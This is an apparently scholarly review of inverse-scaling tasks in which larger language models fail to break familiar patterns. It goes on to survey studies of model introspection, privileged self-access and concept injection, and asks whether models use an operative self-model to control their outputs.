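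A model learns the endings of familiar phrases in pretraining and stores them in its parameters, so it can complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" even though the word appears nowhere earlier in the prompt. An instruction to change the ending therefore competes with the model's memory, whereas an instruction to break an alternating sequence competes with a pattern in the prompt.

### Three tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize

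The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by McKenzie and colleagues, received 99 entries and gave awards to 11. Three of the winning tasks test whether a model can depart from a likely continuation.

| Task | Items | Example | Correct answer | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | 1,428 | Write six symbols that alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly. The prompt supplies A, B, A, B, A. | A | B |
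| Memo Trap | 936 | Write a quote that ends in "heavy". The prompt supplies "Absence makes the heart grow". | heavy | fonder |
| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | Repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios". The prompt supplies the copy up to that word. | prios | priors |

Induction heads should make Pattern Match Suppression harder and Resisting Correction easier. In Resisting Correction, the misspelled sentence is already in the prompt, so copying what came next the first time gives the correct answer. The opposing tendency, to correct the spelling, is learned from ordinary text, where "priors" is far more common than "prios".

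People found the tasks easy. Crowd workers checked random samples of at least 50 items per task and agreed with the official answer on every item. A model that imitated those workers perfectly would therefore have passed all three tasks.

For each item, the organisers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two options and counted the more probable one as its answer, so the model didn't have to write anything. Random guessing would score 50%.

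### Larger models often did worse

All the models did badly on Pattern Match Suppression. In every series except GPT-3, the smallest version scored above zero. Among the larger models, only GPT-4, GPT-4 RLHF and GPT-3 FeedME scored above zero. GPT-4 RLHF is an early version of GPT-4 fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the FeedME models had extra training on model-written answers that people had rated highly.

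A score of zero is much worse than guessing. It means that a model gave the expected symbol the higher probability on every item, so it must have detected the patterns. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models did slightly better because they were worse at detecting patterns.

Results from different stages of training fit this explanation. Anthropic's base models, apart from the smallest, suddenly became less accurate after about a billion tokens of training. They may have been forming induction heads at that point, but this is a guess, because McKenzie and colleagues measured only the models' answers.

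Zero accuracy also doesn't prove that the instruction had no effect. Suppose that without the instruction, B's logit is 5 higher than A's, which gives B 99.3% of their combined probability. If the instruction reduces the gap to 1, B still has 73% and the answer is still wrong. Accuracy improves only if the instruction raises A's logit above B's.

On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily as models got larger in most series. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM improved slightly at the largest sizes, but their accuracy still fell overall from above 50% to below it. GPT-4 scored lower than every GPT-3 model.

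On Resisting Correction, small models usually repeated the error, while larger ones corrected it more often. Accuracy fell more steeply with size for GPT-3 FeedME and Anthropic's RLHF models, even though their extra training was meant to make them better at following instructions. Perhaps this training also strengthened their tendency to fix mistakes, because human raters preferred correct spelling. The test may also have disadvantaged Anthropic's models, because the organisers didn't use the dialogue format those models normally received.

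### Problems with the tasks

McKenzie and colleagues admit that "unexpected" is underspecified in Pattern Match Suppression. C would also be an unexpected ending to A, B, A, B, A, but the test compares only A and B. This ambiguity can't fully explain the scores, because the crowd workers had no trouble choosing the intended answer. The pattern task in the Situational Awareness Dataset avoids it by checking whether a base model gives the ending a low probability.

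Memo Trap can mark a model wrong even if it would have followed the instruction. A model told to end a sentence with "heavy" might be about to write "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy". It would then give "fonder" a high probability as the next word and fail the item. McKenzie and colleagues suggest putting a full stop after each option to rule out longer endings, but the example they print already has one, so the problem may affect only some of the items.

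All three tasks also measured what a model would write immediately, with no opportunity to work out the expected continuation and avoid it.

### Larger models and worked examples

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the tests on four sizes of PaLM. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the original contest. In a U-shaped trend, scores fall as models get larger and then rise again.

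The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the random-example condition, each test item came with a different solved item from the same dataset. In the fixed-example condition, the same solved item came before every test item. The last condition added written reasoning to the fixed example.

| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | Original | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
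| | Random example | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |
| | Fixed example | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | Fixed example with reasoning | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |
| Memo Trap | Original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| | Random example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| | Fixed example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| | Fixed example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Resisting Correction | Original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
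| | Random example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| | Fixed example | 96.1 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| | Fixed example with reasoning | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.1 |

With the original prompts, accuracy on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction already followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as models got larger. The recovery was only partial, because the largest model still scored lower than the smallest on both tasks. Accuracy on Pattern Match Suppression did not really recover, since the largest model got only one or two of the 1,428 items right.

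With one worked example in the prompt, the trend for Pattern Match Suppression became U-shaped only when Wei and colleagues chose the example at random. The largest model scored 24.4% with a random example and 0.2% with a fixed one. Even 24.4% is well below chance, so the model had not learned in general to avoid the expected symbol.

Random examples may have helped because some closely resembled the test item. If an example showed A, B, A, B, A followed by another A, an induction head could raise the logit of A by copying that ending. The model would then break the alternating pattern by imitating an earlier example. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

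More examples did not always help either. McKenzie and colleagues put up to 72 examples in a prompt, as far as each model's context allowed. The added examples improved the trend on Pattern Match Suppression. On Resisting Correction, accuracy rose as examples were added but fell at the two highest counts, in all three model series they tested this way.

Wei and colleagues suggest that U-shaped trends occur when a task contains a "distractor task", which is easier but misleading. Small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, so they score near chance. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and score worse. The largest models can ignore the distractor and do the real task.

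This fits Memo Trap, where the smallest PaLM model scored 54.6% and the next two scored below 35%. It fits the other two tasks less well, because the smallest model scored 92.6% on Resisting Correction and 4.8% on Pattern Match Suppression, neither of which is near chance. Copying seems a better explanation for both scores, since a small model that mostly copied from the prompt would do well on the first task and badly on the second.

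Reasoning made the largest difference. In the fixed example for Pattern Match Suppression, the prompt listed six asterisks and then five @ signs. The worked reasoning stated that a sixth @ would be predictable, so the answer was an asterisk. Once a model has written down the expected symbol, it only has to choose the other one.

Wei and colleagues write that results with reasoning improve with model size, but on this task the 8-billion-parameter model did best by a wide margin. The scores with reasoning are also not strictly comparable with the others, because the models had to write out an answer in a set form. The smallest model rarely managed this, which probably explains its fall from 96.1% to 0.8% on Resisting Correction.

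### Longer reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, three models from 2025 that can reason before they answer. They varied the amount of reasoning, using token limits combined with keywords from "don't think" to "ultrathink" for Claude, and the built-in low, medium and high settings for the two OpenAI models.

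More reasoning mostly helped or made little difference. All three models became more accurate on Resisting Correction as they reasoned for longer, and Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on Pattern Match Suppression. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, and its accuracy then stayed level as the reasoning got longer.

When it reasoned, Claude Sonnet 4 may have taken "write a quote" to mean a real quotation, which would favour the familiar ending. The OpenAI models can't answer without reasoning, so their results don't show whether they would have had the same trouble as earlier models when answering directly.

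Longer reasoning can reduce accuracy on other tasks. When Gema and colleagues added irrelevant mathematics to a simple question about counting two objects, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning therefore does not improve accuracy in general, and its benefit on the prize tasks probably comes from identifying the expected continuation before choosing an answer.

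### Related tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for the three prize tasks on models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from tests of other instructions that conflict with what a model usually writes.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions of this kind, half in English and half in Chinese. Some require deliberate flaws, such as one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. Others require a set number of wrong answers, such as exactly five out of ten. Another model marked the responses, and the researchers report that it agreed with human experts 98% of the time after they tuned it. The table gives percentage scores for some of the models.

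| Model | Deliberate flaws, English | Deliberate flaws, Chinese | Wrong answers, English | Wrong answers, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning | 88.4 | 74.4 | 78.9 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 83.7 | 81.4 | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 83.7 | 72.9 | 90.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 56.6 | 71.3 | 58.4 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.9 | 20.4 |
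| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.0 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 26.2 |

To write deliberate typing errors, a model has to resist the same habit as in Resisting Correction, and the best models usually succeeded. Reasoning was again associated with better scores. The two Qwen3 models also differ in post-training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them, but Zhang and colleagues found that a single ByteDance model also scored better with reasoning switched on than off.

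The differences between languages are harder to explain. With reasoning, Qwen3-235B scored 58% in English and 95% in Chinese when instructed to give wrong answers. The Chinese score shows that the model can do the task, so some of its English failures probably come from how it interprets the request.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested more recent models, five sizes of Qwen3.5 from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They told the models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. The failure rate counts only questions that a model answers correctly under normal instructions:

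failure rate = questions where it still gives the normal answer ÷ questions it normally gets right

This separates failure to follow the instruction from failure to identify the correct option, since a model that can't identify it might choose a wrong one by accident. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the smallest model failed 96%, 80% and 71% of the time, while the largest failed 4%, 0.5% and 1% of the time. Choosing at random among the four options would give a failure rate of 25%. The scores came directly from the logits of the four letters, so the larger models could reverse their usual behaviour without writing any reasoning.

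The failure rate is less informative for arithmetic. If the normal answer is 12 and a model gives 20 instead of 24, it has not followed the instruction, but the rate doesn't count this as a failure. MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, was also an exception to the trend. The largest model solved 97% of its problems under normal instructions but returned the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. The wording of the instructions mattered most for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

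Larger models did better overall on the multiple-choice tasks but worse in the original contest. The difference is probably due more to post-training than to size, since most of the contest's models were base models and all the Qwen3.5 models were trained to follow instructions. The two studies also used different tasks, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

Learned facts can still override a prompt in recent models. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models had to turn structured data into text and preserve every value exactly. When the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. This resembles Resisting Correction, except that the model corrected a fact instead of a spelling. An automatic judge found about twice as many unsupported statements when small and medium-sized models received false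 data as when they received true data, but little difference for large models.

### Marking a single answer

A tester can mark a single answer to a pattern-breaking task as right or wrong. If a sequence has alternated between A and B, B is due next, and the instruction calls for an unexpected final symbol, then B is wrong on every run and for every model. More runs show how reliably a model succeeds. An instruction to produce heads and tails in a 70/30 split can only be tested over many runs, because either result is acceptable on a single run.

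A model can also tell from the prompt how to break the pattern, because the sequence shows which symbol would come next and the instruction calls for a different one. For a proverb, it also needs to know the usual ending.

Pattern breaking also needs much less precision than producing a 70/30 split. The logit of A only has to be higher than that of B, whereas the split needs a specific gap between them. GPT-4o's gap of 14.75 was too large for a 70/30 split, but the same gap in favour of A would break the pattern almost every time. Post-training that concentrates probability on one answer can therefore make a model worse at output control without making it worse at breaking patterns.

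## What an operative self-model would be, and the evidence that models have one

An operative self-model is information about itself that a system uses to choose its outputs, whether or not it can state that information. A system that stores facts about itself without using them this way doesn't have one, and neither does a system whose outputs fit its characteristics only by coincidence.

### A gauge and a timer

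Two robot vacuum cleaners have to return to their chargers before their batteries run out. One reads its battery gauge and returns when 20% of the charge is left. The other returns after 60 minutes. With a new battery, which lasts 75 minutes, they return at the same time. With an old battery, which lasts 50 minutes, the robot with the gauge returns after 40 minutes, and the robot with the timer runs out of charge before it returns.

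A tester who had only new batteries could still tell the robots apart by tampering with the gauge. If the gauge falsely shows 20% on a full battery, the robot that reads it returns at once. The robot with the timer may have a gauge too, but a false reading doesn't change when it returns.

The robot with the gauge has a very small operative self-model. The timer suits the other robot only because an engineer once measured a similar battery. Stored information can also serve as a self-model. If a robot stored its battery life as 75 minutes and used that figure to work out how far it could travel, it would be using a fact about itself, even if the figure later went out of date.

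The same tests apply to a language model that answers "heads" 80% of the time by default and has to answer it 70% of the time. At temperature 1, it could estimate its default and lower its logit gap by the amount needed to reach 70%, which is 0.54 here. It could also always lower the gap by 0.54, or always set it to 0.85, without estimating its default. The table shows the resulting share of "heads" in three situations.

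| Method | Default is 80% | Later training moves the default to 60% | Default is 80%, but a researcher changes the internal estimate to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the default and correct it | 70% | 70% | 86% |
| Always lower the gap by 0.54 | 70% | 47% | 70% |
| Always set the gap to 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Only the model that estimates its default will make errors when that estimate is false. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, so the evidence must come from other tasks.

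### What does not count as a self-model

A model can make true statements about itself without having an operative self-model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, because its developers trained it to write that.

Models don't always apply general knowledge about language models to themselves. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* reports a test in which Google's Gemini wrote that it had no sampling temperature, although it also wrote that "traditional language models" have one.

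Skill at following instructions is different too, because a model can misquote a proverb on request without any information about itself.

A model can also produce the right output with a fixed routine, such as converting a random string into an answer. Like the timer, the routine works because it suits the task.

### What the self-model would have to contain

To produce a requested split by correcting its own tendencies, a model would need to use three pieces of information:

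- Its answers are random draws.
- It has a default output distribution, such as 80% "heads".
- A particular change in its internal activity would shift that distribution by the required amount.

The model need not be able to put any of this into words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* quotes the closest published definition, from the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, who define introspection as a process in which a system represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control its behaviour.

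Most experiments test what models report about themselves. When an accurate report depends on information about the model, the model has used that information to produce the report, but it may not use it in its other answers. A model could also use information that it can't report, which these experiments would miss.

### Privileged access

Privileged access is a system's ability to learn about itself in a way that an outside observer with the same behavioural data cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. People know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while anyone else has to infer it from that behaviour.

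Privileged access and an operative self-model can each exist without the other. If a user tells a model that it answers "heads" 80% of the time, and the model uses this figure to correct itself, the model has an operative self-model based on information that anyone could have collected. Conversely, a model might report its own tendencies better than any observer could but not use that knowledge when it answers.

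Researchers nevertheless test for privileged access because it rules out a simple explanation of accurate self-reports, that the model is applying general knowledge about language models. Their standards for it differ. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) requires that a stronger model given the same training data be unable to report the same fact about the original model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires that the process behind the self-report be more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

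Anyone can estimate an output tendency, such as how often a model answers "heads", by running the model 1,000 times. A model that could get the same figure from its own activity in one step would still have privileged access under the second standard, which takes computation into account, because the observer's method requires far more of it.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models questions about how they would answer hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second character of the answer it would write if asked to continue a list of animals. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Before being trained on this task, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question.

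The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that behaviour. On sets of prompts held back from training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, the advantage can't come simply from one model being more capable. GPT-3.5's advantage was less than one percentage point.

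One of their results concerns how well a model can predict its default output distribution. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, so a model with accurate information about itself should give "a" a probability of 70% when it predicts that character. For lists of animals, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was still 21.3 after training.

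The training examples contained only the model's most likely answers, not these probabilities. This is some of the best evidence that a model can access its default output distribution, at least after training. The improvement was smaller when Llama had to predict other properties of its answers.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself would change when its behaviour did. They took the GPT-4o version that they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not on any predictions of its new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

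Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the requested property. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models couldn't beat the guessing rule on properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a network can't compute a whole review before it produces the first token.

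A model that simulated its answer in this way would be using information about itself to choose its report. But that information might exist only while the model was considering the question, so the result doesn't show that the model uses it at other times. The advantage was also missing on one task where it would have been useful, predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user challenged it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

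### Models that resemble each other

A model may also predict its own outputs better than another model can because the two models have different tendencies. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways. GPT-4o's tendencies could interfere when it predicts Llama's outputs, while Llama's tendencies would lead it to the right answer even if it had no special access to them.

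Song and colleagues therefore compared 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. For each pair of sentences, they measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and by how much. They then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one answer over the other. They did the same with pairs of words that could continue a text.

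If a model had privileged access to its probabilities, its prompted answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a near-identical model, but they didn't. Answers and probabilities matched better when they came from more similar models, with no extra benefit when they came from the same model. In the sentence test, the correlation between prompted answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model.

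This is strong evidence that a model's statements about language aren't simply reports of its own probabilities. It is weaker evidence that models can't access those probabilities, because the questions were about good English and likely words, not about the model. A model could have information about its own probabilities without using it to answer such questions. Song and colleagues also didn't train the models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues found that models had almost no ability to do this before training.

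Later studies disagree about whether training produces privileged access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models explain their own internal features better than other models do, even when the other models are more capable. It also reports that a model explains another model's features better when the two are more similar, which fits the objection about similarity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and each predicted these effects for the other model as well as that model did for itself.

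Some evidence that models have a self-model comes from models without special training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model explains its answer, and a second model uses the explanation to predict how the first will behave on other questions. The predictions were better when the explanation came from the model that gave the answer than when it came from another model, even a stronger one. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning, also had the advantage.

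The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. That is a fair summary, but the studies differ in so many ways that their results don't directly contradict each other.

### Estimating how often something will happen

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested newer models on several kinds of questions about their own behaviour. In one task, a model estimates how often a feature would appear in its answers if it answered the same prompt many times. This is close to what output control would require, because the model has to treat its answer as one draw from a distribution.

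In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate the probability that its solution to a programming problem would call at least one function from a list of built-ins, such as max(). It answered 0.92, but only one of its five solutions did. If 0.92 were correct, a result this low would occur in only about one in 5,200 sets of five solutions. It explained that max() is the usual way to write such code. It seems to have estimated how often programmers call these functions instead of how often it does.

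Zeng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. They found that current models had some skill at these tasks but were far from perfect. They measured skill as the improvement over a simple rule based only on the model's overall habits. If a change to the prompt alters a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time and shows no skill.

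Capable models can be badly wrong about how a change to a prompt will affect their answers. When Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a mathematics problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models predicted that their answer would stay the same, even though they were given the changed prompt when they made the prediction.

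Reinforcement learning improved the overall scores of three families of open-weight models, with some improvement on tasks they weren't trained on. Tests across models suggested that these gains did not come from privileged access. They could still contribute to an operative self-model, since a model could learn its tendencies from training examples and then use that knowledge. But Zeng and colleagues scored only the accuracy of the predictions, and did not test whether the models' ordinary answers drew on what they had learned.

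*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) takes a harsher view. It tested twelve models from six laboratories on nine public benchmarks, and argues that what models say about themselves is generic. More capable models did not tend to describe their behaviour in other contexts more accurately. Opus 4.7's mistake about its code fits this account.

Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could then state that their code was insecure. In their study of grammar, Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining text may already have linked such code with descriptions of it.

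An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues makes that explanation less likely. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models reported those weights accurately, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). Because the weights were random, the models could hardly have guessed them from other text. The models may have stored the information during training instead of reading it from their activity as they answered, but stored information can still be part of an operative self-model.

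### The dispute over temperature

A model's temperature seems a good subject for a self-report because it can change between conversations, so the model can't have learned its current value in training. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* counts Gemini's correct guesses of its temperature as introspection in a lightweight sense. Under the paper's definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. The guesses qualify because the temperature affected the sentence Gemini based them on.

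The same paper rejects Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, so the account probably imitated human descriptions of writing.

In their reply, Song, Lederman and colleagues compare the temperature case to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and concludes that they have a fever. The conclusion is accurate, and the fever helped cause it, but anyone else could have reached it by reading the thermometer.

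Their experiments support this comparison. They told four GPT and Gemini models to write either a factual sentence or a "crazy" one, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

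Failure on this task is weak evidence about whether a model has information on its own logits, because the network doesn't receive the temperature as an input. Whether temperature is a fact about the model depends on whether the sampler counts as part of the model. *Heads or Tails* (2025) includes it, defining a language model as a probability distribution together with the function that samples from it.

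A model could still find private evidence of its temperature in its earlier tokens. If the decoder keeps picking tokens that the network gave low probabilities, the temperature is probably high. An observer who has only the text doesn't have those probabilities. The models in the temperature study apparently didn't use this evidence in their reports.

### Injected concepts

To check whether a report depends on an internal state, Lindsey changed the state directly. This resembles tampering with the robot's gauge, and he calls the method concept injection:

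1. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity just before it answered a request to talk about a word, such as "dust".
2. He subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern associated with "dust".
3. In a new conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.
4. He added the pattern to the model's activity while it read the question and answered.

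An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. The ordinary versions of the Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general shift towards "yes" can't explain the result.

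The ability was narrow and unreliable. When Lindsey left out the explanation about injected thoughts and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. None of the base models he tested reported injections correctly more often than it reported them falsely, so post-training seems to matter.

Singh and colleagues argue that Lindsey's test can't separate awareness of an injection from a response to anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey tested, because only Anthropic can alter those models' internal activity.

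*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept. This is hard to reconcile with Lindsey's 20%, which counts only answers that named the right concept, unless the models in the two studies differ.

Singh and colleagues also want evidence that a model represents its own states *as* its own. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever total activity passed a threshold could be accurate without representing its states this way. The definition of an operative self-model is less strict. The robot with the gauge also follows a threshold rule, but it still uses information about its battery.

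Their criticism applies more strongly to experiments that don't alter the model's activity. Ji-An and colleagues had models learn from examples to predict labels that the researchers calculated from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels just as well from the input words alone. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

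Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to testing what a model would answer by default. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that point in the conversation, it said it had intended the word. Its judgement therefore depended on a record of its earlier activity as well as on the visible text. That record contains some information about what the model was going to write, but nobody has shown that it contains the probabilities of different answers.

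### Information that models use without reporting it

The evidence that most closely fits the definition of an operative self-model comes from effects on ordinary output. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared how five assistants from different developers processed their own answers and one another's. Each model's next-token probabilities were most concentrated when it was reading its own text. Since this held for all five, it can't be explained by one model writing unusually predictable text.

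The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear in those with about 70 billion. It was absent in the OLMo 3 base model and appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but at that stage only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation.

Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of surprise, which measures how unlikely the latest token was under the model's own earlier predictions. This signal affects how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Even a base model's probabilities became more concentrated as it wrote at a low temperature, and less concentrated at a high one. The temperature therefore affects later probabilities through the sampled tokens, even though models can't reliably report what the temperature is.

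The surprise signal counts as an operative self-model in a minimal sense, because it compares the text with the model's own predictions and changes what the model does next. But it only measures how well the model predicted a token that has already appeared, so a model that has to answer with a single word can't use it to detect that it would say "heads" 80% of the time by default.

Evidence also suggests that models internally mark which text is theirs. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked for such a mark in 25 open-weight models and found it in 13. After researchers edited the part of the activity that carries the mark, some models could no longer recognise their own messages. The edit also changed the role that a model took in a game that did not involve identifying who had written a message. The mark therefore affects behaviour as well as reports, but it only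 identifies the author of a text and does not indicate how likely the model was to write it.

### Information about how to shift an output

There is less evidence that models have information about how to change their own tendencies. Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The internal pattern for that word became stronger than normal. It also became stronger when he told them not to think about the word, but by less. All the models he tested showed this effect.

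An instruction can therefore change a model's internal activity without changing the text it writes. But the model doesn't need to predict how much its activity will change, because reading a word is enough to activate the pattern for it. Ji-An and colleagues gave models a more precise target, telling them to raise or lower a measure of their own activity. The models had some success, but Singh and colleagues point out that the models could have done this by changing the meaning of the text they wrote.

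None of these experiments tested whether a model can move a probability by a set amount when told to. The surprise signal changes how widely a model spreads its probabilities, not the gap between the probabilities of two chosen words.

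## Whether passing shows a self-model or only skill at following instructions

When a model passes an anti-imitation task, one might conclude that it has an operative self-model. This argument has three premises:

1. No model can pass the task by continuing likely text.
2. A model that passes must therefore guide its outputs by information about those outputs.
3. A model that uses information in this way has an operative self-model.

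The phrase "information about those outputs" could mean either what the instruction requires, such as 70% "heads", or what the model tends to do, such as answering "heads" 80% of the time by default. To pass deliberately, a model has to use the requirement, which is a fact about the task, but it may not need to use its tendency, which is a fact about the model.

### Training on suitable samples

A model can pass by continuing likely text if it was trained on suitable samples, such as the single random draws on which Baldelli and colleagues trained their models.

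One could reply that these models did more than copy, because they also improved on distributions they weren't trained on. The researchers trained them on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. One of the new families had four peaks at locations given in the prompt, while no training family had more than one peak inside its range. The training typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four, on the new families and on new settings of the old ones. The models must have used the numbers in each new prompt to set their probabilities.

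But imitation can also extend to new cases, such as a coded message nobody has written before. The premise therefore holds only if the training set lacks suitable examples, which outsiders can't check for most commercial models.

The training also shows how a model can correct a bias without keeping any information about it. Suppose the model gives "heads" a probability p, and "heads" makes up a share q of the training examples. On average, training on the next-token loss lowers the logit of "heads" in proportion to p − q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.7, the change is proportional to 0.1, and it falls to zero when p reaches 0.7. The training procedure measures the model's tendency at every step, but the finished model doesn't need that measurement. It may be like the robot vacuum cleaner with a timer, which doesn't need to measure its battery because an engineer once measured one to set the timer.

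### Random strings and stated breaks

A model can pass some tasks without special training, using only what is in the prompt. Misaki and Akiba's String Seed of Thought prompt gives the model a random-string method that doesn't depend on its default output distribution. A pattern-breaking prompt includes both the pattern and the instruction to break it.

A defender of the argument could point out that a model might choose the random-string method unprompted because it has information that its direct answers are biased. That would count as an operative self-model, even if the model had only read that language models favour the number 7 and applied this to itself. A tester could check for this by leaving the method out of the prompt, telling the model that its direct answers are unbiased, and seeing whether it stops using random strings.

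A similar reply applies to tasks that require breaking a pattern. After A, B, A, B, A, the early layers of a network may raise the logit of B, and a later layer could then lower the logit of whatever symbol the early layers favour. Such a network would be using information about its own provisional answer. But a network could also compute from the sequence that B is due and output A instead. Both networks would give the same answer, so a tester would have to intervene to distinguish them. If the tester raised the logit of C in the early layers and the later layer then lowered it, the network would be responding to its own prediction.

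In batch generation, a model literally uses information about its outputs when it balances new answers against its earlier ones. But that information is in the text, and it might not matter who wrote the text. If the model balances another author's half-finished list equally well, it is using information about the list rather than about itself.

### Whether following an instruction requires self-reference

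Perhaps a model can't follow any instruction about its outputs without referring to itself. The instruction "answer 'heads' 70% of the time" applies to whoever has to answer. A model might have the information that a certain assistant should do this and still not act on it, unless it also represented itself as that assistant.

The philosopher John Perry gives the best-known argument for this view in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess. He stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would not explain why he stopped, unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

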